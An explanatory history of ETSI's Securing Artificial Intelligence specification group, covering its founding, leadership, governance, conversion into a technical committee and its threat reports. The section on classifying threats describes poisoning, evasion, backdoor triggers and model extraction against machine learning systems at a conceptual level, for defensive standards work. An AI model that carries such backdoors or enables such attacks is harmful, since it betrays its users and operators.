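# ETSI's Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence (ISG SAI), 2019–2023

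## What was ISG SAI, and who founded and led it?

The Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence (ISG SAI) was a working group of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) that ran from October 2019 until December 2023, when ETSI converted it into a permanent technical committee. Its members studied how to protect AI systems from attack, counter attacks that use AI, and use AI to help defend other systems. They wrote non-binding reports that informed engineers and policymakers. Alex Leadbeater of the British telecoms company BT chaired the group for three years, and Scott Cadzow, a security consultant, chaired it for the last ten months.

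ETSI is a not-for-profit association founded in 1988 and based in Sophia Antipolis, in the south of France. It is one of three European standards organisations that the EU recognises, along with CEN and CENELEC. According to ETSI's *Annual Report 2019* (2020), it had 923 members in the year ISG SAI began, a quarter of them small or medium-sized firms. Its members include manufacturers, network operators, ministries, regulators and universities.

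A technical standard is a common description of how to build something or how it must behave. A handset from one company works on another company's network because phone makers and network operators follow the same standard. Security standards have a slightly different purpose, which Leadbeater (2021) described in *Vision of the Future*, a set of slides for a panel on certification, as providing an achievable common minimum level of protection against defined threats.

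The group dealt mostly with machine learning, in which an algorithm works out rules from data instead of a programmer writing them. Cadzow's deliberately crude summary, in Cybersecurity Magazine's *Finding the butterfly*, is that the software finds correlations in data, uses them to predict what will happen next, and gets more accurate with feedback. To train a spam filter, for example, developers collect thousands of messages, label each one as spam or not, and let the algorithm adjust the filter's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels. The resulting model is then deployed to sort new, unlabelled mail. ETSI (2021) likewise divided a model's life into development and deployment, and attackers have different openings in each. A spammer can slip mislabelled messages into the training data during development, which is called poisoning, or word a message so that the deployed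 filter lets it through, which is called evasion.

### Launch and mandate

Several ETSI groups were already working on AI for running networks before ISG SAI existed. Dirk Weiler, the chairman of the board, wrote in the annual report for 2019 that ETSI had good reasons not to have an "AI committee", as the subject spanned so many disciplines. ETSI still created a separate group for AI security. Its Security Week in June 2019 included a full day on AI, where speakers looked for gaps in existing security practice that new standards might close (ETSI, 2019). ETSI announced ISG SAI in October and set the first meeting for the 23rd of that month.

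In its launch statement, ETSI (2019) said it founded the group because machines that make their own decisions may act against the people who rely on them, "either by design or as a result of malicious intent". A recruitment system built to screen out applicants by some personal trait does harm by design; ETSI used an example of this kind years later, in its *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023*. An otherwise sound system that an intruder has tampered with does harm through malicious intent. This wording doesn't cover systems that go wrong by accident. Perhaps the founders thought of accidents as ordinary safety engineering, or perhaps the press release wasn't meant to be that precise. By July 2022, ETSI (2022) was describing the group's subject as errors in AI algorithms as well as misuses of them.

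Security teams commonly work in a cycle of identifying their assets and the threats to them, protecting those assets, detecting breaches and responding to them. ETSI also thought that this cycle needed to be reconsidered when an autonomous machine was involved, but did not explain why in 2019. The activity report for 2023 gives a partial explanation, the "accelerated learning curve of machines". Presumably the worry is that an attacking system can adapt faster than people can complete the cycle.

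The mandate had three parts:

- **Securing AI from attack**, where an AI component is the thing that needs defending. In ETSI's magazine Leadbeater gave poisoning and evasion as examples, along with the theft of a model or its training data.
- **Mitigating against AI**, where AI is itself the problem or sharpens a conventional attack. Deepfakes belong here, and so does malware that AI helps to disguise.
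- **Using AI to enhance security**, for instance to detect and deflect a virus attack on a computer network.

These overlap in practice. A malware detector that uses AI is a defence, but attackers can try to fool it, so it needs securing too. The group made no recommendations for particular applications or algorithms, so its reports applied widely but left organisations such as hospitals and banks to work out the details themselves.

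### Founders and members

ETSI named five founding members: BT, a British telecoms operator; Telefónica, a Spanish telecoms operator; Huawei Technologies, a Chinese maker of network equipment and phones; the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's technical authority on cyber security; and Cadzow Communications, Scott Cadzow's consultancy. ETSI wrote that the founders "include" these five, so there may have been others.

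The list of named founders is dominated by telecoms and is rather British. It includes no American company and no firm whose main business was AI, as one would expect of a group inside ETSI. The founders were mostly buyers of AI or suppliers of networks that would contain it, and the leading AI research laboratories of the time were absent.

There appears to be no public list or count of ISG SAI's members, which makes it harder to establish who joined later. ETSI has published membership lists for some of its other specification groups, including one on radio technology (*List of ISG RIS Members and Participants*). Leadbeater wrote in 2022 that ISG SAI's members came from service operators, academia, government institutions and manufacturers, but gave no number. Philip Mills and Paul Miller, of the Centre for Secure Information Technologies at Queen's University Belfast, led the work on the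 first report. InterDigital, an American company that does research on mobile and video technology, took part from 2020.

A disclaimer in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020) attributes the document's contents to the members who took part in the group, not necessarily to ETSI's whole membership. Without a list of those members, an outsider cannot tell whether the group that approved it included a dozen organisations or a hundred.

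### The first work items

At the launch, ETSI planned three documents. One was a threat ontology, a structured account of who attacks what, and through which weakness. ETSI said people had no common understanding of what counts as an attack on AI, or of how one might be created, hosted and spread. The ontology would give different industries a shared vocabulary and cover AI as the target of an attack, as the attacker and as the defence. It also had to define how threats to AI differ from threats to other computer systems, because without that difference there would be little need for a separate group.

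The problem statement was meant to define the threats, rank them by priority and recommend actions, which would set the scope and timetable of the group's later work. It was modelled on an earlier ETSI document on network functions virtualisation, which means running a network's functions as software on general-purpose servers. ETSI credited that document with guiding the whole virtualisation effort and making "security by design" possible. The model was a natural choice for a telecoms group, but the analogy is a little loose. ETSI's members were specifying the architecture for virtualised networks themselves, so they could write security into it, whereas other people were building most of the AI.

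The third document was a report on the data supply chain, prompted by a shortage of suitable training data. Developers often have to use worse data instead, and attackers who tamper with data can damage the model that learns from it. The report would survey how developers obtain data and review existing projects on data-sharing protocols. It would then use these findings to set out what standards should require to keep shared data intact and confidential.

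By January 2020 the members had added two more items, a report on mitigation strategies and one on security testing. At the launch, ETSI had called the ontology and the problem statement "specifications", but it published all of these documents as reports.

### Leadbeater's case for security

The group chose its officers at its second meeting, in January 2020. ETSI (2020) announced Leadbeater as chair, Kate Reed of the NCSC as first vice chair and Tieyan Li of Huawei as second vice chair, so three of the five named founders held all the posts. Leadbeater, an electronic engineer who had started out in satellite communications, ran BT's standards work and by early 2021 also chaired TC CYBER, ETSI's cybersecurity committee. The members planned to meet next in Sophia Antipolis that April. Covid-19 then forced ETSI to postpone its events or hold them online for more than two years, and much of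 the group's work under Leadbeater must have been done by video call.

When ETSI (2021) announced the group's first report in January 2021, Leadbeater said that there were many discussions of AI ethics but "none on standards around securing AI". He expanded on this in a 6GWorld interview, *The Common Ground of AI Ethics and Security Concerns*. He thought ethics was easy to grasp, especially when something goes visibly wrong, as when a chatbot turns racist. But he blamed some of those failures on poor security or on badly designed feedback loops, which feed a system's results and its users' reactions back into it. He argued that ethical AI depends on security, because nobody can promise that a system will act ethically if outsiders can manipulate it.

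He also argued that the usual IT security precautions would not carry over to AI, because AI systems have layers that ordinary software lacks, including data sources, models and feedback loops, and there is no simple test for recognising trouble. He said that AI also tends to creep into products without anyone fully intending it.

Much of this seems right, since a model that somebody has tampered with can't be trusted to be fair. But security can't simply come first, with ethics added later, because security measures can themselves make a model less fair. Leadbeater said in 2022 that defences that filter or throttle data may introduce bias or exclude some people. For example, a developer who guards against poisoning by removing unusual training examples may remove genuine records of a minority, which would make the model more secure but less fair.

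The word "none" is also hard to take literally. The European Commission, in its plan for standardisation, records that the international bodies ISO and IEC had set up a committee on AI, and that CEN and CENELEC had started a focus group in December 2018. Those dealt with AI in general. But in the slides of February 2021, only weeks after the "none" remark, Leadbeater listed AI security among the fields where standards bodies coordinated less efficiently than they could, which suggests that other bodies were already working on it. By 2022 he was claiming only that ISG SAI was the first group in any standards body created specifically to study how to secure AI. That is more defensible, although it is ETSI's own account of itself.

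Leadbeater told 6GWorld in 2021 that the group would spend a year and a half to two years on the high-level picture and then start developing technical mitigations. The group had a different chair by the end of that period.

### Cadzow and the wider "S"

The members elected Scott Cadzow to succeed Alex Leadbeater at their 17th meeting, in February 2023. Leadbeater had left BT the month before to join the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, but ETSI gave no reason for the change in leadership. He continued to work at ETSI after the move. ETSI's biography *Alex Leadbeater* describes him as chair of TC CYBER while at the GSMA. Cadzow had been active in ETSI since 1995, mostly on security, and ETSI (2023) made him a Fellow that March.

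Cadzow wanted the group to become the "centre of excellence" on securing AI for the EU and for other standards bodies. He had in mind the EU's AI Act, which was still being negotiated and would need standards to support it. In his view, the "S" in SAI could also stand for safe, societal or suitable, because AI had to be all of these as well as secure to be useful (ETSI, 2023).

"Safe" is the clearest of the additions because it covers the accidental failures that the 2019 wording left out. By the end of the year, ETSI had given "societal" some meaning by writing about protecting at-risk populations, such as people whom others might target with AI-generated content. "Suitable" stayed vague, and ETSI's only explanation of it concerned the suitability of standards for the market. In the same notice, ETSI conceded that the boundaries of AI and the meaning of "secure" were uncertain. The group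 took a risk by adopting three more words that are at least as hard to define, because a standard eventually has to contain something an engineer can check.

However, the draft AI Act was about safety and fundamental rights as much as security, and a group that dealt only with security could have addressed only a small part of it. The break with Leadbeater's years was also less sharp than the slogan makes it look. The 2020 problem statement had already discussed bias, ethics and explainability. Leadbeater treated security as the foundation of ethical behaviour, and Cadzow included safety and society in the group's own job description.

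The vice chairs also changed. In 2023 the members elected Alec Brusilovsky of InterDigital as vice chair for a two-year term. MyChesCo, a local news site in Pennsylvania, reported that he would serve beside vice chairs from Huawei and from SBS (Small Business Standards), which represents small firms in European standardisation. That line-up did not include the NCSC, which had supplied the first vice chair in 2020. Brusilovsky had led the group's studies on hardware, on privacy and on AI in telecoms networks. He was still vice chair in October 2023, according to *Nomination for 3GPP TSG SA WG3* (2023), InterDigital's letter proposing him for another office.

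The group ended before his term did. Its successor, the Technical Committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence, held its first meeting on 4 December 2023 and elected Cadzow as chair (ETSI, 2023). By February 2026, the committee was one of two doing most of ETSI's work on AI and data, according to Mueck's *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026).

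## Why was it an industry specification group, and why did that change in 2023?

ETSI probably used an industry specification group (ISG) because AI security was a new subject that needed study before anyone could write standards for it, and because an ISG could bring in organisations from outside ETSI. But an ISG could not produce European Standards or work on standards that the European Commission had requested. By 2023 the EU was preparing several laws that would need such standards, and in December ETSI moved the work to a permanent committee.

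### The rules for an ISG

The ETSI Directives (ETSI, 2020) set out the rules for ISGs. The board adopted the relevant part on 15 November 2019, about three weeks after ISG SAI's first meeting, so ETSI founded the group under an earlier edition, which may have differed in some details.

Four ETSI members, or organisations applying to become members, were enough to propose an ISG. They applied to the Director-General, ETSI's chief executive, who decided after consulting the board. Their proposal had to include terms of reference, a time plan and an estimate of resources, and explain why any overlap with ETSI's existing groups was desirable. Four members could also propose a technical committee, but only the board could create one. Technical committees were semi-permanent, while an ISG's first term could last up to two years.

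Any full or associate member of ETSI could join an ISG and vote in it by signing the group's member agreement. Outside organisations could attend if they signed a participant agreement and accepted ETSI's intellectual property policy. They could not vote, but they could make technical contributions and serve as rapporteur, the main contact for a document while the group drafts it. ETSI charges such participants a fee per person per meeting day. Technical committees were much more closed. A committee's chair could invite a non-member for three meetings or six months, whichever was shorter, and the guest could submit documents only for information.

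Members tried to reach consensus, which ETSI defines as no sustained opposition from any important interest and which does not require unanimity. If they failed, the chair could call a vote, in which a proposal needed 71% of the weighted votes cast. If it fell short, the chair recounted the votes of full members alone. Full members are those established in Europe, broadly defined, so a proposal with strong European support could pass over objections from elsewhere. Committees used the same system, but an ISG could write a different one into its member agreement, such as a simple majority with equal votes.

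The Director-General could extend an ISG by up to two years at a time if the group asked and showed that its results contributed to ETSI's wider work programme. ISG SAI must have received at least one extension, presumably in the autumn of 2021. Two full terms, counted from its first meeting, would have ended on 23 October 2023, six weeks before the new committee met, so ETSI may have granted a second, short extension or counted from a later date.

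The type of group also determined which documents it could publish. ETSI separates documents that only inform from those that set requirements:

| Document | Who approves it | Does it set requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Group Report (GR) | The ISG | No |
| Group Specification (GS) | The ISG | Yes |
| Technical Report (TR) | The technical committee | No |
| Technical Specification (TS) | The technical committee | Yes |
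| European Standard (EN) | National standards bodies, through a public enquiry and a weighted vote | Yes |

### What the format offered and what it ruled out

In an October 2023 conference talk, *The Challenge of Standards for Securing AI*, Cadzow (2023) said the group had spent four years "in a pre-standards role". That role fits the rules for ISGs well. People had not yet agreed on the threats that a security standard for AI would address, and an ISG gave the founders time to define them without committing ETSI to a permanent body. If AI security had turned out not to need its own standards, ETSI could have let the group lapse after two years.

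However, Cadzow was speaking in retrospect and may have made the history sound more orderly than it was. In January 2020, ETSI said it had created the group "to develop technical specifications", so the founders perhaps expected to start writing requirements sooner than they did.

The format saved less time than it might seem, and most of the saving came at the start. A new technical committee had to select its chair before the board would approve the committee, whereas ISG SAI did not choose one until its second meeting. Both ISGs and technical committees approve their own reports, and only European Standards have to go through a slow national vote.

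Access for outsiders probably mattered more. Universities and AI companies had much of the expertise in attacking machine learning, and many had little other reason to join a telecoms standards body. Without a membership list, it's unclear how many joined.

In return, the group gave up any direct part in EU standardisation requests. Under the Directives, an ISG "shall not" deal with work mandated by the European Commission or by EFTA, the trade association of Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It also "should not" deal with issues such as health, safety and the public interest, though in ETSI's drafting language "should" marks a recommendation, not a ban. Cadzow wanted the group to cover safety and society as well, which went against this advice. If the recommendation was still in force in 2023, his plans were a reason to become a committee whatever the EU did.

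### Why not TC CYBER?

The obvious alternative was TC CYBER, the cybersecurity committee that Leadbeater also came to chair. If the 2019 rules on overlap applied, the founders had to justify a separate group, probably by arguing that attacks on AI differed from ordinary ones. TC CYBER also had no regular way for non-members to take part.

By 2023 SAI and TC CYBER had divided the work between them. According to Cadzow, SAI covered security across all forms of AI, starting with machine learning, and TC CYBER built SAI's advice into two existing specifications, on risk analysis and on countermeasures. Another committee, TC MTS, dealt with testing. The ISG's findings could therefore lead to requirements even if the ISG never wrote any itself. Cadzow also described a very wide remit for SAI, including supply chains, privacy, ethics, liability "and everything else". Much of that would have been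 out of place in a cybersecurity committee.

A working group inside TC CYBER could still have done much of this, at least for ETSI's own members, without anyone having to pass advice from one body to another. ETSI could again have chosen this arrangement in 2023, because its Directives allowed an existing committee to take over an ISG's activity and place it in a working group, but it created a new committee instead. The most likely reasons are that the remit was broad and the group already had its own chair, members and programme.

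### The request for AI Act standards

The most important of the coming laws was the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. It sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in areas such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and the Commission asks European standards organisations to supply the technical detail. A European Standard written in response to such a request to support an EU law is called a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). This gives companies a strong reason to follow harmonised standards, and gives the organisations that write them considerable influence over what the law means in practice.

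The Commission included ETSI at first. Table.Media's *AI* (2022), a May news report, lists CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as the bodies that were to develop the standards. Frost (2022), in *Standardization request in support of safe & trustworthy artificial intelligence*, wrote that all three considered the work within their competence. Frost, who chaired the group that coordinates AI work across ETSI, expected "the appropriate technical committees" to do it, which would have left out ISG SAI.

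By December the European Commission had dropped ETSI, addressing its *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) to CEN and CENELEC alone. The request covered ten topics, including cybersecurity, and set a deadline of January 2025. CEN and CENELEC had to consult ETSI about contributing to the cybersecurity standards, to the security aspects of the other nine topics and to any specifications for particular kinds of AI system. If the three organisations couldn't agree on a role for ETSI, CEN and CENELEC only had to explain why. In the preamble the Commission acknowledged ETSI's expertise in security but did not explain why it had left ETSI out. The German industry association Bitkom said in *Standardisation Request AI* that it was "highly concerned" about the exclusion.

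The European Commission issued the final request on 22 May 2023, again to CEN and CENELEC, and they accepted it. In June 2025 the Commission replaced it with a new request, because the AI Act had become law and the two organisations had reported significant delays. The Commission again did not address the request to ETSI, but it now required CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate and report how they had done so.

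ETSI had wanted a much larger part. According to the European Commission's plan for standardisation, it had proposed joint work "from the beginning" with JTC 21, the committee in which CEN and CENELEC develop AI standards. It wanted the closest of the five forms of cooperation that the three organisations recognise, in which their members sit on a single committee and each organisation votes separately. A draft passes only if all of them approve it, so ETSI would in effect have had a veto. In the 2025 request the Commission was still telling CEN and CENELEC to try to establish "appropriate modes of cooperation" with ETSI, which suggests they had not settled on one.

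ISG SAI's status can't explain the exclusion. The Commission sends its requests to ETSI as an organisation, and ETSI had technical committees that could have done the work, including TC CYBER.

### The conversion to TC SAI

ETSI converted the group about six months after the Commission had issued the final AI Act request. ETSI (2023) explained that it wanted to be able "to directly contribute to standardization requests". It mentioned three EU laws that might lead to such requests: the AI Act; the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements; and NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity in essential services such as energy and transport. In its activity report for 2023, ETSI added that the members had recognised that standards would be needed "for some time". This was a good reason to have a permanent committee, because an ISG had to justify itself again every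 two years.

The argument from standardisation requests was weak for the AI Act. Committee status removed an obstacle inside ETSI, but ETSI could still contribute only through CEN and CENELEC. The argument was stronger for the Cyber Resilience Act, because the European Commission addressed its request for that law, *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), to all three organisations.

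The conversion also had a drawback, since outside participants who preferred not to join ETSI would have lost their regular place in the work. The transfer procedure in the Directives required the Director-General to encourage the ISG's outside participants to become members and to help them do so.

The new committee, TC SAI, kept Cadzow as chair and adopted 11 work items. Some continued the ISG's work, such as reports on the traceability of AI models and on collaborative AI, and others were new, including one on critical security controls for AI. The committee also planned two technical specifications, one on the security of AI computing platforms and one on terminology. Cadzow (2024) expected two to four more items from the ISG in late February. By May 2025 the committee had published 16 documents, according to Cadzow (2025), though some were ISG reports reissued under new numbers.

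### TS 104 223 and EN 304 223

In April 2025 TC SAI published TS 104 223, a technical specification that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. It contains 13 principles, which expand into 72 more detailed provisions and cover a system's life from design to disposal (ETSI, 2025). One provision requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share, so that recipients can check whether anybody has altered the files. Developers who give outside customers access to a model through a programming interface must also guard against attacks by that route, for instance by limiting how often a customer can query the model.

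An ISG could have written requirements like these in a Group Specification, but it could not have turned them into a European Standard, as TC SAI did. A public enquiry and national vote ran from September to December 2025, and the text became EN 304 223 on 8 December. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and to withdraw any conflicting standards. The move to a European Standard was quick. The 2020 Directives required documents on emerging technologies to remain technical specifications until their provisions had become "stable", and this one had been published only about five months before the enquiry began.

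EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard for the AI Act, because ETSI did not write it in response to the Commission's request. A company that follows every provision therefore gets no presumption that it has met the act's cybersecurity requirements, although following them might well help it do so.

The standard's text also originated outside ISG SAI. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it builds on guidelines from the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, and on the British government's code of practice. The definition of end-users in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) still mentions "the voluntary Code". None of the standard's 25 references is to an ISG SAI report. The ISG's studies may have helped the committee's members to judge the text, but the most visible link between the group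 and the standard is the NCSC, which helped to found the group in 2019 and later co-wrote the guidelines.

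## How did the group define and classify threats to AI?

ISG SAI's members set out the threats in two reports. The problem statement of December 2020 describes how attackers could interfere with a machine learning system, from data collection through to updates. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology* (2022) relates those attacks to the people who carry them out and the weaknesses they exploit, and links them to ETSI's existing method for scoring risk. The group's classification of attacks has lasted better than some of its assumptions, particularly that AI would stay narrow.

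### What counts as AI, and where it is vulnerable

ETSI defined AI as a system's ability to handle procedures and explicit or implicit representations for tasks that people would call intelligent if a human did them. The group didn't explain the two kinds of representation, but presumably a written rule is explicit and the numbers inside a trained model are implicit. The definition depends on what people regard as intelligent and arguably covers a pocket calculator. The members admitted the definition was broad, so they concentrated on machine learning.

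The group then went through the life of a model in eight stages and asked which of three properties an attacker could damage at each. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access information. Integrity means that information and its processing are accurate and complete. Availability means that authorised users can use the system when they need it. The group counted only problems specific to machine learning.

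| Stage | What happens | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Developers collect data from sensors, files and other sources | Integrity |
| Data curation | They clean, convert and label the data | Integrity |
| Model design | They choose the model's structure and how it will learn | Nothing specific to machine learning |
| Software build | They write or assemble the code | Nothing specific to machine learning |
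| Training | The algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs are accurate enough | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| Testing | They try the model on data held back from training | Availability |
| Deployment | The model handles real inputs | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| Updates | They change the model or its software | Integrity, availability |

The group considered training the most critical stage because it sets the system's basic behaviour. Data can also leak at this stage. For instance, if a developer uses someone else's training software, that software could hide pieces of the private training data in spare bits of the model's parameters, and an attacker could read them out later.

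The entries for availability are a little odd, because poisoned data counts as a threat to integrity when developers collect it but to availability when they train on it. The reason seems to be that a model that gives wrong answers is not providing the service, but by that reasoning almost any loss of integrity is also a loss of availability. ETSI put this better in 2022, when it wrote that wrong outputs damage integrity and amount to a loss of availability only if the damage is serious enough.

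### Four kinds of attack

The problem statement describes poisoning, evasion, backdoors and reverse engineering. For example, a carmaker might be training a model to read road signs, and an attacker might want it to misread stop signs.

The most direct way to poison a model that reads road signs is to add pictures of stop signs labelled as speed limits to its training data. This can be very hard to notice, because training sets are large and often come from many sources. ETSI also counted interference with the learning process as poisoning. In federated learning, for example, many participants train models on their own private data and a developer combines the results, so one dishonest participant can contribute a corrupted model. Someone could also replace the finished model file, which is much like an ordinary hack.

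In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input without altering the model. For example, the attacker might put a few stickers on a stop sign so that the car classifies it as something else. Researchers demonstrated such an attack on traffic signs at a computer vision conference in 2018. The carmaker would find no trace of tampering in the system, because the attacker changed only the sign.

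To use a backdoor, an attacker must act both during training and after the model is in use. For example, the attacker could train a model to read any sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit. The model reads every other sign correctly and passes its tests, but when the attacker later sticks a yellow square on a stop sign, the model misreads it. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by publishing a model for other developers to build on, since their models can inherit the hidden behaviour.

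In reverse engineering, an attacker tries to find out how a model works or what data it learned from. The attacker could submit thousands of pictures to the sign reader, record its answers and use them to build a close copy. Researchers reproduced machine learning systems this way in 2016. A related attack, membership inference, reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, which would matter a great deal if a hospital had trained the model on its patients' records. Another, model inversion, works back from a model's output to the input that produced it.

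The group could draw on earlier work, as its bibliography lists a taxonomy of such attacks by NIST, the American standards agency. The group kept misuse separate from these four attacks. For example, a speech generator used to imitate someone and get past a bank's voice check is working correctly, and the harm comes from the person using it.

### Security and trust

The members gave more pages to bias, ethics and explainability than to the four attacks, but concluded that these three topics were mostly not security problems. They reasoned that a biased system may simply fail to do its job, and that ethical concerns affect whether people trust a system but have no direct bearing on confidentiality, integrity or availability. They considered explainability "more related to assurance and trust than to security" (ETSI). One of their examples was a diagnostic system in Korea that nobody had attacked.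 Its conclusions matched those of medical experts only half the time, so doctors would have had good reason not to rely on it.

The distinction is useful because treating every fault in AI as a security problem would have given the group too much to cover, but it isn't clean. The report's example of bias appearing after deployment is a 2016 chatbot that began posting offensive messages within hours because internet trolls had manipulated it. This was a successful attack on a deployed AI system. Explainability also has a security use, since an operator who can't tell why a model made a decision will struggle to distinguish sabotage from an ordinary error.

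By 2022 the group had moved some way towards treating trust itself as a target. ETSI described attackers who flood a security analyst with false alarms until the analyst stops trusting the AI tool, and classed this "reputational compromise" as a loss of availability. It also warned that users may trust AI too much. For example, an AI antivirus program may recognise only the malware families in its training data, while its users assume it will catch new ones.

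### Why an ontology?

ETSI already had a list of threat types, arranged as a tree. Forgery, for example, is a kind of manipulation, which is a kind of threat. Poisoning fits into this tree as a kind of information corruption. ETSI thought the tree left out too much because it showed only that one thing is a kind of another. An intruder may have to intercept data before posing as a legitimate user, but a simple tree can't easily show that one attack depends on another. It also can't show one-way relations such as trust.

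An ontology can include relations of any sort. ETSI wrote them as short statements with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "ThreatAgent enacts Threat", where a threat agent is whoever or whatever carries out an attack. The members also expressed the idea as an equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ + µ

Here Y is the subject being explained, each X is a concept that bears on it, each β is that concept's relation to Y, and µ covers the concepts nobody has identified yet. They offered this only as an illustration, and it is not a very good one, because relations such as "enacts" and "protects" cannot be added together.

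AI can play four roles in this scheme:

- It can take the place of a human attacker.
- It can be one of the system's assets, which somebody may attack.
- It can be a countermeasure that protects other assets.
- It can be a specific threat to a known weakness.

The first and last roles are hard to tell apart. Perhaps the difference is between a program that chooses its own victims and a cloned voice that a human criminal uses as a tool, but the group gave no examples. Otherwise, the roles follow the three parts of the group's mandate fairly closely.

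The finished ontology is small. It classes an AI attacker as a threat agent and an AI defence as a countermeasure, both able to observe the results of an attack and adapt. ETSI strongly recommended rewriting its existing threat documents in the same form, but did not do so in the ontology report.

The group had also promised to explain how threats to AI differ from other threats. Its best answers are in the discussion around the ontology. Training data is a new kind of asset, because anyone who can change it can change what the system does. A machine learning system may not have a single correct output for testers to check, so small variations can hide deliberate tampering. The damage is hard to undo, since removing the effect of malicious data may require retraining the model on a large amount of reliable data. It can also spread to every product built on the same model. These differences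 make a reasonable case for having had a separate group.

### Do, learn or reveal

ETSI also sorted attacks more simply, by whether the attacker wants a model to do, learn or reveal the wrong thing. Evasion attacks make it do the wrong thing, as when a malware author alters a program so that a security product labels it harmless. Poisoning and backdoor attacks make it learn the wrong thing. Attacks that steal the model or its training data make it reveal the wrong thing.

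This classification starts from the attacker's aims and is easier to remember than the 2020 list. The three aims often form a sequence. A criminal might first steal a close copy of a malware detector, then test disguised malware against the copy until some gets through. A backdoor attack likewise makes the model learn something wrong so that it later does something wrong.

### A worked risk calculation

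The group used ETSI's Threat, Vulnerability, Risk Analysis method (TVRA) to consider how AI affects risk. In the TVRA edition published the same month as the ontology, ETSI (2022) defined risk as likelihood multiplied by impact, each scored from 1 to 3. A result of 1 or 2 is a minor risk, 3 or 4 is major, and 6 or 9 is critical.

In one of the ontology's examples, criminals used voice-imitation software to persuade an energy company employee to transfer $240,000. The scores below compare this fraud with the same trick performed by a human mimic. They are illustrative, because ETSI did not score this case.

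Impact is medium in both cases, or 2 on the scale, because the company can't ignore a loss of $240,000 but the loss probably doesn't threaten the business. To find the likelihood, an analyst adds up points for how hard the attack is, with more points meaning a harder attack. The analyst then combines the total with a threat level, which reflects the attacker's skill, resources and motivation. The example assumes a moderate threat level throughout.

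| | Human mimic | Voice software |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to two months: 7 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total difficulty** | **20** | **11** |
| Likelihood | Unlikely: 1 | Likely: 3 |
| Impact | Medium: 2 | Medium: 2 |
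| **Risk** | **2 (minor)** | **6 (critical)** |

The software saves the criminals time and practice, and that alone turns a minor risk into a critical one. If the software were still hard to get, the analyst would score it as specialised equipment and add 4 points, for a total of 15. The likelihood would then be "possible" (2) and the risk 4, which is major. The same fraud can therefore become a more serious risk because its tools become easier to obtain. This is what the group meant when it wrote that AI mostly raises the likelihood of an attack rather than its impact.

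### The 2025 revisions

After the group became a technical committee, it reissued both reports. ETSI published the new problem statement, TR 104 221, in January 2025. It still sets no requirements, and its text is largely the same. The committee added references to the AI Act, including its requirement to test high-risk systems. It also added a ninth stage, "Results", between deployment and updates, but the table of risks still covers only the other eight. The most substantial change is on bias. The committee wrote that many problems of bias, including the 2016 chatbot, were "wider societal security issues" that technical standards should take into account. This fits Cadzow's wish for the "S" in SAI to stand for "societal" as well.

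The ontology changed more, at least in status. ETSI published it in March as a technical specification, TS 104 050, titled *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025). According to AI Standards Hub's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), the aim was a common terminology for AI in line with that of CEN and ISO. The committee therefore adopted an international standard on AI vocabulary and added formal definitions of narrow, general and superhuman AI. It also made one recommendation a requirement, so users of the specification "shall" now consider AI in connection with attackers, attacks, weaknesses and vulnerabilities. It seems hard to check whether a company has complied.

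The committee also cut the chapter on risk assessment, including the four roles and the impact scale, but left in a cross-reference to it. Some of this material may have moved to the TVRA method, since its February edition includes two annexes on AI (ETSI, 2025).

### How the assumptions have held up

In 2020 the group wrote that there were many theoretical attacks on AI but that practical ones with enough motivation and impact were "less common". Its chapter on real-world attacks tends to support this. The ad-blocker section describes an academic security analysis, the malware section mostly describes a better detector, and the handwriting and speech sections describe research that criminals could misuse. The chapter describes only deepfakes as already used extensively for fraud and hoaxes.

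In the 2025 revision, ETSI replaced this judgement and wrote that practical attacks "are being observed" increasingly, particularly with generative AI and deepfakes. But deepfakes are attacks that use AI, so their spread doesn't show that attacks on AI, such as poisoning or evasion, have become common. The committee also kept a sentence from the 2020 text saying that many theoretical attacks are "of academic interest only" because attackers lack motivation or reward. That explanation is weaker now that companies let AI models read email, write software and act on a user's behalf, because attackers have much more to gain from subverting them. The original judgement was probably fair in 2020, but it is not a safe basis for planning in 2026.

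The group's claim that impact is "immutable irrespective of the mode of attack" was doubtful from the start because it conflicts with TVRA. Under that method, ETSI adds up to 2 points to the impact score, to a maximum of 3, when an attacker strikes many times. The claim is reasonable for a single attack, since $240,000 is the same loss whether a person or a program imitated the voice. But if the fraudsters used their software to call dozens of the energy company's employees, the impact would rise from 2 to 3 and the risk from 6 to 9. The group expected AI to increase the scale of attacks "dramatically", so it should have expected the impact to rise as well.

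In January 2025, ETSI cited a forecast that practical attacks would increase "in impact and viability", but in March ETSI (2025) repeated that AI was unlikely to change the impact of a successful attack. The two statements may use "impact" in different senses, but readers using both reports as guidance would have trouble reconciling them.

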